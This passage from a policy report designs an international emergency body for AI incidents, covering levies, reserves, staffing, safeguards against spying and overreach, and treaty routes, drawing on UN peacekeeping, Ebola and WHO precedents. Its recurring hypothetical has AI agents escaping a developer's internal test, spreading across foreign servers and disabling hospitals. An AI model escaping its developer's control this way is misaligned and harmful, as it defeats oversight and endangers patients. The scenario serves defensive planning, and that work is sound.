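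2. The funds pay victims for damage beyond that limit, up to a higher one.
3. Governments report which companies in their territory received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea that year.
4. The funds bill those companies directly, in proportion to the amount each received.

Suppose the funds need $20 million and the reported total is 1.5 billion tonnes of oil. A refiner that received 30 million tonnes, or 2% of the total, would owe $400,000. It would owe this even if it had nothing to do with the spill, so the funds can send the bills without first deciding who was at fault. This would help in the test case, where an argument over fault could last for years.

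Direct billing also keeps the money out of national budgets, so a parliament can't withhold it over an unrelated dispute with the body. But the funds depend on governments to report the tonnages, and some report late or not at all. The United States never joined and has its own fund, while China has joined only for Hong Kong. A levy that depended on the home states of the leading AI developers could miss most of the industry if those states did not join.

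The oil funds don't need oil-producing countries to be members, because they charge the companies that receive the oil. An AI levy could charge developers on their sales in member states. An American company would pay a share based on its sales in Germany or Japan, even if the United States stayed outside the treaty. The US government might call this a tax on American companies and threaten tariffs, as it has over digital services taxes.

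### What to measure

*The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*, a paper from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), proposes how to divide an industry contribution among companies. SCSP is an American think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its proposed forum would bring governments and AI companies together to agree on compatible rules, and wouldn't respond to incidents. Governments would pay most of the budget, in proportion to their votes. Companies would pay a minority share, divided according to market capitalisation (the total value of a company's shares).

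Market capitalisation is easy to look up for a listed company, but it is a poor measure of AI activity. A firm that earns most of its money from telephones or advertising could pay a larger levy than a specialist developer with a riskier model. A private company has no daily share price, only an estimate of its value from its last funding round.

Computing power is more closely tied to the body's concerns, because training the most capable models takes a great deal of it. Large data centres are also hard to hide. But a developer could reduce its levy by training more efficiently without making the model any safer, and outsiders would struggle to check how much computing went into one model. A levy on all computing would also fall on unrelated work such as weather forecasting.

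Auditors already check revenue, which also reflects a company's ability to pay. The main weakness of basing a levy on revenue is that a developer that gives its model away may earn almost nothing from it, even when thousands of people run it.

The best arrangement is probably to use computing power to decide which companies must pay, and revenue to decide how much. A company above the computing threshold that sold nothing would owe a fixed minimum fee. If companies had to provide $30 million of a $100 million budget and their combined AI sales in member states were $300 billion, the rate would be 0.01%. A company with $60 billion of those sales would owe $6 million.

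That is a small expense for a company of that size but a large part of the body's budget, so the body's managers might hesitate to criticise the company. SCSP warns that it would "undercut the entire initiative" if people thought corporate funding had led to corporate control. It proposes keeping companies' share of both the money and the votes below the governments' share. Governments together would have two-thirds of the votes and companies one-third. If decisions needed a two-thirds majority, the companies could block one with the help of a single government.

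Developers that help fund an emergency body should have no votes in it, because a developer could then vote on an investigation into itself. Sharing votes may be reasonable in a forum that writes common rules, since companies know what is practical. In an emergency body, companies should pay a charge fixed by treaty and have no right to choose what the money is for. National tax authorities could collect the charge, so that a company unhappy with an investigation couldn't cancel its payment.

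### Start-up money from foundations

A levy would take years to negotiate, but charitable foundations could pay much sooner. Harris and Deb (2024), in *Philanthropy's Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, propose that one or more donors give tens of millions of dollars to run a temporary institution for three years, with 50 to 60 experts working in one place. The UN would take over the institution after three years, or ideally sooner.

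The price is plausible, since 55 experts at $200,000 a year each would cost $33 million over three years, before travel and computing. Harris and Deb argue that foundations can decide faster than governments and accept more risk of failure. They add that governments hesitate to restrain themselves before their rivals do, so an outside donor may have to go first. Deb works for Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, and may therefore favour philanthropy, but the point about speed is hard to dispute. Foundations also helped fund the UN's advisory body on AI, which let it start without waiting for member states.

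The proposed institution would mainly help governments write compatible laws and technical standards. In the proposal, "rapid response" means quick help for legislators. The same kind of gift could pay for an emergency body's early preparations, such as a list of available experts, secure software and joint exercises. It would be less suitable for an operation that a powerful government opposed, since a foundation based in A might come under pressure to withdraw.

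The UN has some experience limiting donors' control over their gifts. Ted Turner announced a gift of $1 billion in 1997, when the United States was withholding its dues, and created the United Nations Foundation to distribute it. The UN set up its own office to oversee how the money was used, and the Deputy Secretary-General chairs that office's advisory board. The gift attracted further donations from companies, governments and individuals.

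The WHO depends more heavily on a single foundation. The Gates Foundation gave it $531 million in 2018 and 2019, about 9% of its budget. Only the United States gave more, at $893 million, or about 15%. A donor that large can influence an organisation without a vote, because managers know which projects it likes.

Harris and Deb accept that the institution would need checks on its funders, but give few details. An AI body could require donors to pay all three years' money upfront, without conditions on its use, and limit each donor to a fifth of the total. It should also refuse money from anyone with a large holding in an AI developer. This last rule would make it harder to raise money, because many of the richest potential donors made their fortunes in technology.

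### How large the reserve must be

Suppose the body has a reserve of $50 million and sends out a team that costs $10 million a month. It bills its members on the first day, but their contributions arrive at the end of the sixth month, a month after the reserve runs out. To cover the gap, the body needs a reserve of at least the monthly cost multiplied by the number of months before contributions arrive, which is $60 million in this case.

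This is the minimum for one incident with steady costs and members who all pay. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Situation | When $50 million runs out | Reserve needed |
|---|---|---|
| One deployment, with full payment after six months | End of month 5 | $60 million |
| The first month costs twice as much | End of month 4 | $70 million |
| A second deployment starts three months after the first | End of month 4 | $90 million |
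| The United States pays nothing, and a second six-month deployment follows the first | End of month 5 | $75.7 million |

The third row assumes that the second deployment costs the same as the first and that its contributions also take six months to arrive. By the end of month 6, before any contributions have arrived, the first team has spent $60 million and the second $30 million.

In the last row, the first deployment costs $60 million. The American share at the UN's 2026 peacekeeping rates is about $15.7 million, so the other members refill the reserve with only $44.3 million. Without the extra $15.7 million at the start, the second team would run out of money after about four and a half months. The reserve would shrink with every deployment until the other members agreed to cover the gap, so the treaty should require them to cover it within a year.

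At $10 million a month, the deployment would cost more to run than Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the best-funded bodies of its kind, which has a reported budget of about £66 million a year, or roughly $7 million a month. In March 2024 Congress allowed the institute's much smaller American counterpart up to $10 million for the year, which would pay for one month of the deployment.

Sixty analysts at $200,000 a year would cost $1 million a month, and travel, computing and security might double that. The bill would approach $10 million only if the body also bought new equipment for D's hospitals or paid to rebuild their records. It would be better to fund that work through insurers, development banks and any compensation D can win from the developer. At $2 million a month, each incident would need $12 million for the six months before contributions arrived, so a $50 million reserve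 could pay for four at once.

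## Staffing the body, giving it access and restraining it

With a reserve, the body can pay analysts from the first day of an incident, but it still has to find them and get them started. It can employ permanent staff, keep a roster of experts who have other jobs, or rely on teams that states pledge in advance. The starting times below are rough estimates for an AI incident, where most specialists can work from their own offices.

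| Arrangement | Who can refuse | Likely start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | Nobody outside the body | Within an hour | Salaries continue between incidents |
| Roster of national experts | Each expert or employer | Within a day | The same incident may keep experts busy at home |
| Teams pledged by states | Each government | Days or weeks | Governments can refuse for political reasons |

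An AI body could afford permanent staff. Cord's *Development of SHIRBRIG and Similar Units for Utilization in U.N Peacekeeping Missions* describes a Dutch study from the mid-1990s of a permanent UN brigade of about 5,000 people. The brigade would have cost at least $500 million to set up and $300 million a year after that. Sixty AI analysts at $200,000 each would cost $12 million a year. Governments also have less reason to fear analysts than soldiers.

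Keeping good people would be harder, because AI companies can pay much more than $200,000. An analyst who waits two years for an emergency will also know little about the newest models. The body could lend its staff to national testing institutes between incidents.

Experts on a roster keep their skills current in their ordinary jobs. The Secretary-General's list of chemical weapons experts works this way, as does much of the nuclear assistance network. But if the agents in the test case spread from D to ten other countries, many of the best experts would be needed to help hospitals at home.

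### The 30- and 90-day targets

In 2000 a panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, examined why United Nations peacekeepers took so long to arrive. Its report proposed that the UN be able to deploy a traditional mission fully within 30 days of a Security Council resolution and a complex one within 90 days, with the complex mission's headquarters working within 15. In November the Council called on everyone concerned to work towards the 30- and 90-day targets (United Nations, 2000).

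The panel reported that governments had listed 147,900 people in a UN database of personnel available at short notice, but kept the right to "just say no" to any request. They refused to send military units far more often than they agreed to. Many also opposed a standing force, reserves of equipment and early planning, and the panel concluded that the UN could not meet the targets under those conditions. In 2003 delegations were still urging UN staff to work towards the targets (United Nations, 2003).

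When the Council decided to enlarge its mission in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide, none of the 19 countries that had pledged standby troops agreed to send them, Cord writes. If each country had independently had a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 19 would refuse would have been only about 1.4%. They more likely refused for similar reasons, such as the danger, so a longer list of pledges might not have helped. In the test case, many governments could likewise refuse D because they wouldn't want to offend A.

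### The standby brigade

In December 1996 Austria, Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland and Sweden agreed to create the Standby High Readiness Brigade (SHIRBRIG). *Das Ende der multinationalen UN-Eingreiftruppe (SHIRBRIG)* (Koops, 2011) reports that they wanted to be able to give the UN 5,000 well-trained soldiers within 15 days. The members trained to common standards and opened a permanent headquarters near Copenhagen, where up to 20 officers planned operations. But each government decided case by case whether to send its troops.

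The brigade's first mission was to monitor a ceasefire between Ethiopia and Eritrea. The Security Council authorised up to 4,200 troops on 15 September 2000. Denmark's government then had to ask parliament for consent, as Folketinget's *F. t. beslutn. vedr. en FN-fredsbevarende operation i Etiopien/Eritrea* shows. On 13 October, the Dutch government decided to take part, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *The Dutch contribution to United Nations Mission in Ethiopia and Eritrea (UNMEE)*. That was 28 days after the Council's vote, so a 30-day target would have left two days to move a marine battalion and its helicopters to East Africa.

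SHIRBRIG sent about 1,300 soldiers, a commander and a headquarters within 60 days of the UN's request. Koops writes that most observers considered the mission a success. But the force was only about a quarter of the planned 5,000-soldier brigade, which the members never supplied in full for any mission.

The permanent officers were more dependable. They helped prepare the UN's planning documents for Côte d'Ivoire within ten days, set up the headquarters of its mission in Liberia in 2003, and sent 17 officers to form the core of an advance mission in Sudan. Koops was the brigade's lessons-learned adviser and regretted its closure, so his assessment may be generous, but the UN's peacekeeping department also praised this work.

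Members gradually lost interest. Wars in Afghanistan and Iraq took up their soldiers, and many promised troops to the European Union's new battlegroups. From 2005 the UN's peacekeeping department also began to treat the brigade's planners as rivals. A permanent liaison officer might have eased the tension, but most members had repeatedly rejected one because they feared losing control. In November 2008 they decided to close the brigade, and SHIRBRIG (2008) said that other forums were better equipped to support the UN. The brigade shut on 30 June 2009.

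The 20 officers near Copenhagen are a better model for an AI body than the 5,000 soldiers, because the officers could start planning while governments were still debating whether to send anyone.

### The UN Ebola mission

The UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response was the UN's first emergency health mission. The presidents of Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone asked the UN on 29 August 2014 to coordinate international help. The Secretary-General proposed the mission on 17 September, the Security Council adopted Resolution 2177 on 18 September, and the General Assembly created the mission the next day. It closed on 31 July 2015.

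Two days is very fast for the Assembly, but the mission's role still had to be settled. UN agencies met in Accra from 15 to 18 October to agree on who would lead each part of the response, so the division of labour came 29 days after the mission began and more than two months after the WHO declared an international emergency.

The United Nations (2016) reviewed the mission through 175 interviews, three round tables and visits to the affected countries. Its creation helped agencies raise money and recruit people, and the Secretary-General's personal involvement made the outbreak a priority across the UN. Two faults are especially relevant to an AI body:

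- The original plan gave the mission a senior WHO official as deputy head, but the final structure didn't include one. The WHO's representative travelled around the region instead. The review found that a deputy based at the mission from the start would have improved its direction and helped it find specialists sooner.
- Other agencies expected more from the mission than it had the resources to do. Some thought it would also maintain essential services and prevent outbreaks in neighbouring countries.

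The UN was reviewing its own work, although the International Peace Institute, a research organisation in New York, helped. *The Mission to Stop Ebola* (Lupel and Snyder, 2017) was a separate evaluation for the institute. Its main message was about quick reaction, flexible operations and cooperation between disciplines, according to The Global Observatory's *Reimagining Crisis Response* (2017). An independent panel on the WHO's performance was more sceptical in 2015 and did not recommend a full UN mission for future health emergencies.

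The sceptics' argument is stronger for AI. A mission created during the test case would spend its first days hiring staff and negotiating with other agencies. An existing body could already have a technical deputy and a published list of what it won't do. D would then know before the incident that the team could help stop the agents but would not rebuild the hospitals' computer systems.

### A small core and a paid roster

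The cheapest workable arrangement is probably a permanent core of about 20 people, backed by a roster. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk day and night takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. Twenty people could cover four desks: one to receive reports, one to study evidence, one to call hosting companies and one to direct the response. At $200,000 each, they would cost $4 million a year.

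The roster could hold 100 experts, each with a contract that pays $10,000 a year and obliges them to start within 12 hours of a call. These payments would add $1 million a year to the body's costs. The experts' employers would sign the contracts too. The body should choose the roster's team leaders in advance, since the Brahimi panel found that leaders of UN missions sometimes met one another for the first time in the field.

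Pledged teams would still be useful for slower work, such as restoring D's records, and bonds might make the pledges more reliable. In proposing a registry of response plans, Mengesha suggests that participants post bonds and lose them if they fail to act when their own stated conditions arise. A government that pledged ten engineers could deposit $500,000 on the same terms. That might discourage careless promises, but a government that feared A would probably give up the money.

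### A network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes could supply many of the people a roster would need. Just Security proposes that they form a standing Rapid Response Network, whose members would have to share data on any cross-border harm within 24 to 48 hours. The network would include China, the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada. Governments would also sign notification agreements obliging them to respond as far as their own laws allow. According to Just Security, such agreements could take effect within months because they need no new treaty organisation.

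A binding deadline would be an improvement, but 48 hours is too long for the first warning. The attack on Hugging Face lasted only three days, and agents in the test case could move to new servers several times before the data arrived. Institutes should send the addresses of hostile servers within an hour and keep the 48-hour deadline for full logs.

Chatham House considers the institute network the best future home for rapid-response teams, but thinks the most feasible first step is to form them among a smaller group of allied countries that already trust one another and share intelligence. Its examples are the members of the EU, the G7, ASEAN (a group of Southeast Asian states) and the Five Eyes (an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). The teams would diagnose threats, help stop them from growing and, ideally, coordinate an international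 response.

The argument for a body made up of allies is strong. Incident logs can reveal how to break into a hospital or get around a model's safeguards, and few governments would send them to a rival within hours. Allied institutes could also begin work while diplomats negotiated China's membership.

But in the test case, an allied team would have trouble whichever country A was. If A were China, its government could dismiss the team as a group of American allies. If A were the United States, the other members might hesitate to criticise the country that supplies much of their intelligence. SHIRBRIG, whose founders were all Western, had a similar problem. Developing countries complained that it undermined the UN's universal character, and the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents many of them, didn't want the brigade to use the UN's name.

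States without an institute would have even less influence. D might have to ask for help from a group it couldn't join, and its request could compete with a member's. Chatham House recommends regional crisis hubs and shared forensic centres for countries with less capacity. These would help if the allied governments paid for them. Those governments should also promise to answer requests from non-members.

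Governments need less trust to share some kinds of information than others. The body could send server addresses and signs of attack to every country, including China, because these reveal few secrets and become useless once the agents move. It could restrict full logs to analysts whom D accepts. Allied teams could then start helping with repairs while the wider multinational body established the facts.

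Institutes are useful because developers voluntarily give them access to unreleased models. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a summary of a closed meeting of 36 experts in December 2025, warns that enforcement duties would undermine the friendly relations this access depends on. Institutes should therefore supply analysts and leave regulators to issue orders. Even then, some developers may share less if they expect foreign governments to see the results.

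### What a team needs before the incident

Even if analysts were at their desks within an hour, the team could lose days over practical and legal questions, six of which governments would have to settle in advance.

Access matters most. Analysts need logs of what the agents did and a way to test the model's behaviour, such as how it reacts when someone tries to shut it down. Chatham House recommends that governments have emergency powers to demand data quickly on reasonable grounds. A might have such a power and decline to use it. B and C could use theirs to get data from the hosting companies. That data would show what the agents did on the rented servers, but not how many other agents had left the developer's test.

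Old records may not fill this gap. The Future Society reports that investigators often can't tell which AI system was involved, how someone had modified it or where else it was running. Public registers don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and the agents in the test case came from an internal test. The Future Society recommends that developers of the most powerful systems keep confidential records of internal use for regulators. These records would help D only if A's regulator agreed to share them.

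The team also needs secure computers with no connection to the internet, because an analyst who ran a captured copy of an agent on an ordinary cloud server could release it again. If the nearest suitable laboratory belonged to A's developer, D's investigation would have to wait.

Confidentiality rules matter because D's logs may contain patients' records and the developer's may contain trade secrets. The Future Society notes that contracts often prevent companies in the AI supply chain from seeing one another's data. B's hosting company might therefore refuse to give the team its logs. B could pass a law letting companies disclose data in an emergency despite such a contract, and the body could remove names before sharing anything more widely.

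Legal immunity would protect analysts who have to examine other people's computers. Without it, opening a copy of a rented server could break B's computer crime laws, and a cautious employer might tell its experts to wait for a prosecutor's opinion. The immunity should cover only work within the mandate, so that an analyst who sold D's patient records could still be prosecuted.

Each country needs a contact point that is available at any hour and can act. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, already run a network of such contacts, but Just Security points out that it serves only members and covers only certain police matters. In the test case, D might call C at night and reach an official who has no authority to disconnect a server. The body should record both the contact and the person who can give that order.

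Exercises would expose many of these faults. The Future Society found that many organisations have never tested their response plans, and that staff may forget their training or find it outdated by newer AI systems. D's hospitals might discover only during the attack that their emergency telephone numbers were stored on the computers that had failed. The body should run at least two exercises a year, including one in which the home state refuses to help.

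### Spying through the Iraq inspections

A team with access to hospitals, data centres and AI laboratories would be very attractive to intelligence agencies. The UN learned about this risk in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent the commission many of its experts, and some governments also gave it intelligence because Iraq was hiding evidence.

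In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military for its own purposes, and American officials acknowledged some of the spying. Iraq had accused the inspectors of spying for years, often to obstruct legitimate work, and the reports made the charge much harder to dismiss. The inspectors had left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return until November 2002.

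Weapons inspectors returned to Iraq under a new UN commission that employed its own staff. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that his inspectors would not gather it for them. An AI body should copy both practices, even though a roster of national experts is cheaper than permanent staff. Any roster experts it does use should sign contracts with the body for the length of an incident and take no instructions from their governments.

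The body should use what it collects only to handle the incident. Analysts could record every file they open and delete their copies after the final review. In most cases they would not need to copy the model's weights, because they could study its behaviour on the developer's own machines. Leaving the weights there would remove the best reason for refusing access, the fear that a rival would steal the model, though other reasons could remain.

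### Cholera in Haiti

Legal immunity protects responders, but it can leave the people they harm without a remedy. In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, where the disease was circulating. Sewage from the camp had polluted a river that many people used for drinking and washing. The epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people.

Lawyers filed claims with the UN for about 5,000 cholera victims in November 2011. The UN had promised Haiti a commission to hear such claims but never set it up, and in 2013 it rejected the claims without considering their merits. Victims then sued in New York. An American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in August 2016, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised to Haitians that December for not doing enough. He proposed $400 million to fight cholera and help those affected, but donors gave only a small part of it.

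Defenders of the UN's immunity reasonably argue that if any national court could hear claims against it, hostile governments could use lawsuits to stop its work. The rapid-response body can keep its immunity from courts and still pay for its mistakes through its own claims panel.

In the test case, the body might give B the wrong address and cut off a clinic unconnected to the agents. The clinic should be able to file a claim and get an answer within 90 days from people who don't work for the body. An insurance policy or a small separate fund could cover the payment, leaving the emergency reserve intact. Before naming a server, analysts should also call the host to ask whether the server supports any essential service, which might take 15 minutes.

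### The WHO's 2009 influenza declaration

A body can also lose trust without hurting anyone directly. On 11 June 2009 the WHO declared a new strain of H1N1 influenza a pandemic, which triggered several governments' contracts to buy vaccine. The disease proved milder than many had feared, and some countries were left with millions of unused doses.

Critics suspected that drug companies had influenced the decision. The WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee secret to protect the members from outside pressure. In 2010 the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that experts who had helped to write earlier WHO guidance on pandemics had received money from drug manufacturers. The WHO published the committee's names only in August that year, when it declared the pandemic over, months after infections had fallen in most places.

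In 2011, an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, an American public health specialist, found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the WHO's decisions, but criticised the secrecy about the committee. The declaration was defensible, since nobody could be sure in June 2009 how dangerous the virus would become.

An AI body would face similar suspicion because many experts have worked for AI companies or own shares in them. Excluding them all would leave too few competent people. The body should publish its advisers' names and financial interests when it acts, and exclude anyone with a stake in the developer under investigation or its main competitors. Advisers may get unwelcome calls if their names are public, but the WHO suffered more harm from keeping its advisers' names secret.

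The WHO's experience also supports expiry dates for the body's orders. An order to isolate servers should end after 72 hours unless the body renews it with fresh evidence. Without an expiry date, officials may leave the order in force because ending it would feel riskier. Renewal has to be simple enough to complete during an emergency, or infected servers could reconnect because someone missed a deadline.

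Independent reviews work only if people have to take part. When SHIRBRIG closed, its members ordered a study of its experience, but only two of the 23 members and observers answered the questionnaire. An AI body should choose reviewers before any incident and require its staff and member states to answer the reviewers' questions. The reviewers should begin within 30 days after a response ends and publish their findings within six months.

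### How much time the restraints would cost

The table estimates the delay each rule would cause in the test case. Only an exercise could show whether the estimates are right.

| Rule | What it requires | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data use | Analysts record the files they open, and the developer can remove unrelated secrets first | Up to 4 hours for the developer's logs, none for D's |
| Compensation | A claims panel and fund exist in advance, and analysts check for essential services | About 15 minutes before each isolation order |
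| Published reasons | The body publishes its evidence and its advisers' interests within a day | None before the order, then about an hour of one person's time |
| Expiry dates | The body renews an order every 72 hours or lets it end | One or two hours of work for each renewal |
| Independent review | Staff keep records and answer questions afterwards | A few minutes an hour for note-taking |

The restraints would therefore delay the first isolation order by about 15 minutes. This short delay is worth accepting to avoid an attack on the wrong clinic, although analysts could skip the check if patients were in immediate danger.

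A determined government could use some of these protections to delay the response. If A had joined the treaty, its developer might claim that every page of its logs contained a trade secret, or A might object to every adviser. The treaty should therefore give the developer four hours to remove secrets, after which the team receives the complete logs. The reviewers should consider objections to an adviser after the response, and the adviser should keep working in the meantime unless the body finds a direct financial interest.

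## Getting states to agree

Safeguards may make governments less afraid of a response body, but governments still have to create it. They could negotiate a new treaty, pass a General Assembly resolution, extend an existing organisation or begin with an agreement among a few states. State D would want a body that starts soon, can bind governments and includes every country, but no route offers all three.

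### Four legal routes

A new treaty can give the body any power its members will accept, including the power to make A preserve its developer's records, but negotiating one can take years. WHO members decided in December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, to negotiate an agreement on future pandemics. They adopted it in May 2025 but left one of the hardest subjects, how countries share virus samples and the resulting vaccines, to a later annex. Each state also decides for itself whether to join a treaty, so A could stay out.

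A General Assembly resolution covers all 193 UN members at once, and no state has to ratify it. It can create a body but can't bind governments, and it can be slow. World leaders agreed in September 2024 to set up the scientific panel on AI, and the Assembly took another eleven months to settle the details. Its approval of the Ebola mission in two days was an exception.

States could give the job to an existing organisation, which already has members, staff and a bank account. Some organisations can also change their rules without waiting for every parliament to approve. Amendments to the International Health Regulations, for example, bind each member that doesn't reject them by a deadline. That rule would suit an AI treaty, whose list of reportable incidents will need frequent changes. But no organisation has AI emergencies in its mandate, and persuading an organisation's members to add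 them could take as much diplomacy as negotiating a new treaty.

A small group of states can go ahead without those that disagree. It can sign a binding treaty or settle for a political understanding, but it can't impose duties on states outside the group.

| Route | Example | Time taken | Binding force | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty | Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Five months from the accident to signature | Binds states that join | Open to all states |
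| New treaty | WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | About three and a half years from the decision to negotiate to adoption | Will bind states that join | Open to all WHO members |
| General Assembly resolution | Scientific panel on AI, 2025 | Eleven months from the leaders' promise | None over governments | All UN members |
| Extension of an existing organisation | Amendments to the health regulations, 2024 | About two years of talks, then 15 months to take effect | Binds members that don't opt out | Existing members |
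| Treaty among a few states | International Energy Agency, 1974 | Nine months from the first conference to signature | Binds members | 16 countries at first |
| Political agreement among a few states | Financial Action Task Force, 1989 | Nine months from the founding summit to its first recommendations | None | 15 countries and the European Commission at first |

States can also combine these routes. Host countries such as B and C could sign a short treaty among themselves, and the Assembly could later connect their organisation to the UN.

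### What made the fastest agreements fast

The two nuclear conventions opened for signature on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion at Chernobyl. By mid-May, both the G7 (a group of large Western economies and Japan) and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had called for an international warning system, so neither side of the Cold War had to persuade the other. Government experts drafted both texts in about four weeks that summer.

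The experts could work so fast because the IAEA had already published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. They turned much of this voluntary advice into legal duties. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), also credits the IAEA with giving governments a place to negotiate. The notification convention needed only three states to bring it into force, and it took effect in October.

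The negotiators left out the most difficult questions. Neither convention set safety standards for reactors, and states didn't adopt a treaty on that until 1994. The conventions also didn't settle who should pay for damage abroad, and the Soviet Union never compensated its neighbours. Under a similar AI treaty, D might get a warning and a team of engineers, but no money to repair its hospitals.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) was a response to the oil crisis that began in October 1973, when Arab producers cut supplies during a war with Israel. The United States invited the main oil-importing countries to Washington the following February, and 16 countries signed the agency's founding treaty on 18 November 1974. They set up the agency inside the OECD and applied the treaty provisionally from that day, without waiting for every parliament to approve.

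The founders of the International Energy Agency went ahead without the states likely to object. Oil producers had no seat. France feared that the agency would provoke the producers and didn't join until 1992, even though the agency had its headquarters in Paris.

The IEA is a close precedent for an AI response body because its members prepared for emergencies together. They promised to store oil and to share it if supplies fell by 7%. Sharing would begin once the agency's staff found a shortage of that size, unless a special majority of members voted to stop it. The importers could share their own oil without anyone else's permission. B and C could likewise agree to switch off servers on their own territory, even if A did not join.

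The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, had an even simpler start. The G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in July 1989 with eight other countries and the European Commission. It published 40 recommendations in April 1990. The founders saved time by giving it no legal force. They had no treaty to ratify, and the task force had no power to investigate crimes or punish anyone.

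The Financial Action Task Force's recommendations gained influence when its members began inspecting one another's laws. From 2000 it also published a list of uncooperative countries and territories. Banks became more careful about doing business there, which put pressure even on governments that had never joined. An AI incident body could similarly name countries whose hosting companies ignore warnings about dangerous servers.

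A former OECD official writing in IPS Journal uses the IEA and FATF to argue that governments should decide what an AI body needs to do before they decide where it belongs. That is good advice, but the founders of the IEA and FATF included most of the large oil importers and financial centres, whose cooperation mattered most. An AI body may lack that advantage, because without the United States and China it would be missing the home states of the leading developers.

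### The Call for Control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal on 21 September 2026 about frontier models, the most capable AI models. According to *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders representing 20 countries and the European Commission signed it at the launch. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but none of the UN Security Council's permanent members.

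Most of the Call concerns prevention. The leaders want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

The leaders ask for less on emergencies. They want governments to share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain capability thresholds.

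Such a threshold depends on what a model can do, whether or not it has done any harm. In the test case, this might have brought governments together months before the agents escaped. But a model below the threshold could disable a hospital without anyone being required to call a meeting. The institution would need a second trigger based on harm, and the power to do more than host a discussion.

*World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Guterres welcomed the Call, and notes that the Call has no legal force and leaves the thresholds for later negotiation. The IPS Journal article supports the proposal but wants its sponsors to add compulsory risk registries and an emergency mechanism. Adding these would help D more than anything now in the text.

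### The Paris Call

On 9 November France's president, Emmanuel Macron, held a meeting with about 50 political leaders, company heads and researchers, many of them by video. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which both governments and developers signed.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris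 Call* (2026).

The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text omits the word. Governments often find verification the hardest part of an agreement, so the difference could matter if the signatories try to turn the declaration into a treaty.

The table separates what the two declarations contain on testing from what they contain on emergencies.

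| Declaration | Testing and prevention | Emergency response |
|---|---|---|
| Call for Control | Mandatory tests before release; independent evaluation; common standards | Shared reports of serious incidents; a possible institution to convene states at capability thresholds |
| Paris Call | A common evaluation framework; results in a standard format; disclosure of known risks | Rapid alert systems; shutdown mechanisms that developers control; a promise to consider a cooperation mechanism |

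The firmest emergency commitment in the Paris Call comes from developers, who promise mechanisms to shut down models "within their control, including during training and internal use". Covering internal use is valuable because the agents in the test case escaped from an internal test. But the promise doesn't cover the agents already running in B and C.

The declaration's signatories describe rapid alerts as "essential" for preventing wider harm, and want to build on existing systems for cybersecurity incidents. They "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about them, but commit only to exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline, name no office to receive alerts and don't oblige anyone to act on them.

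Critics have focused on this lack of enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* that he did not object to the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. The French safety group CeSIA also complained that the text had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French government's communiqué.

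The text the Paris signatories agreed to is not binding, as critics say. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also began with non-binding recommendations, but its members went on to check one another's compliance. The Paris signatories have not yet arranged such checks. As a first step, national testing institutes could test each developer's shutdown mechanism once a year and publish whether it worked.

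### What Washington and Beijing would accept

The United States has opposed broad international commitments on AI for some time. Both it and Britain refused to sign a declaration at an earlier Paris summit in February 2025. Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Of the two countries, only Britain has since signed the Paris Call.

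The American position is more consistent than it may seem, because a direct channel to Beijing lets Washington exchange warnings with its main rival without admitting foreign inspectors, being bound by majority votes or paying for an international body. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the Security Council another reason for caution in September: "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand." The shortage of expertise is real, but it is also a reason to hire engineers.

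Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the American position to incentives. The leading companies are mostly American, and the United States can regulate them at home, so it gains little by accepting international limits. This reasoning works for limits on development but less well for emergencies. American hospitals could be in D's position, and if the agents were running on servers in third countries, Washington would need those countries to act. Its channel to Beijing would not include them.

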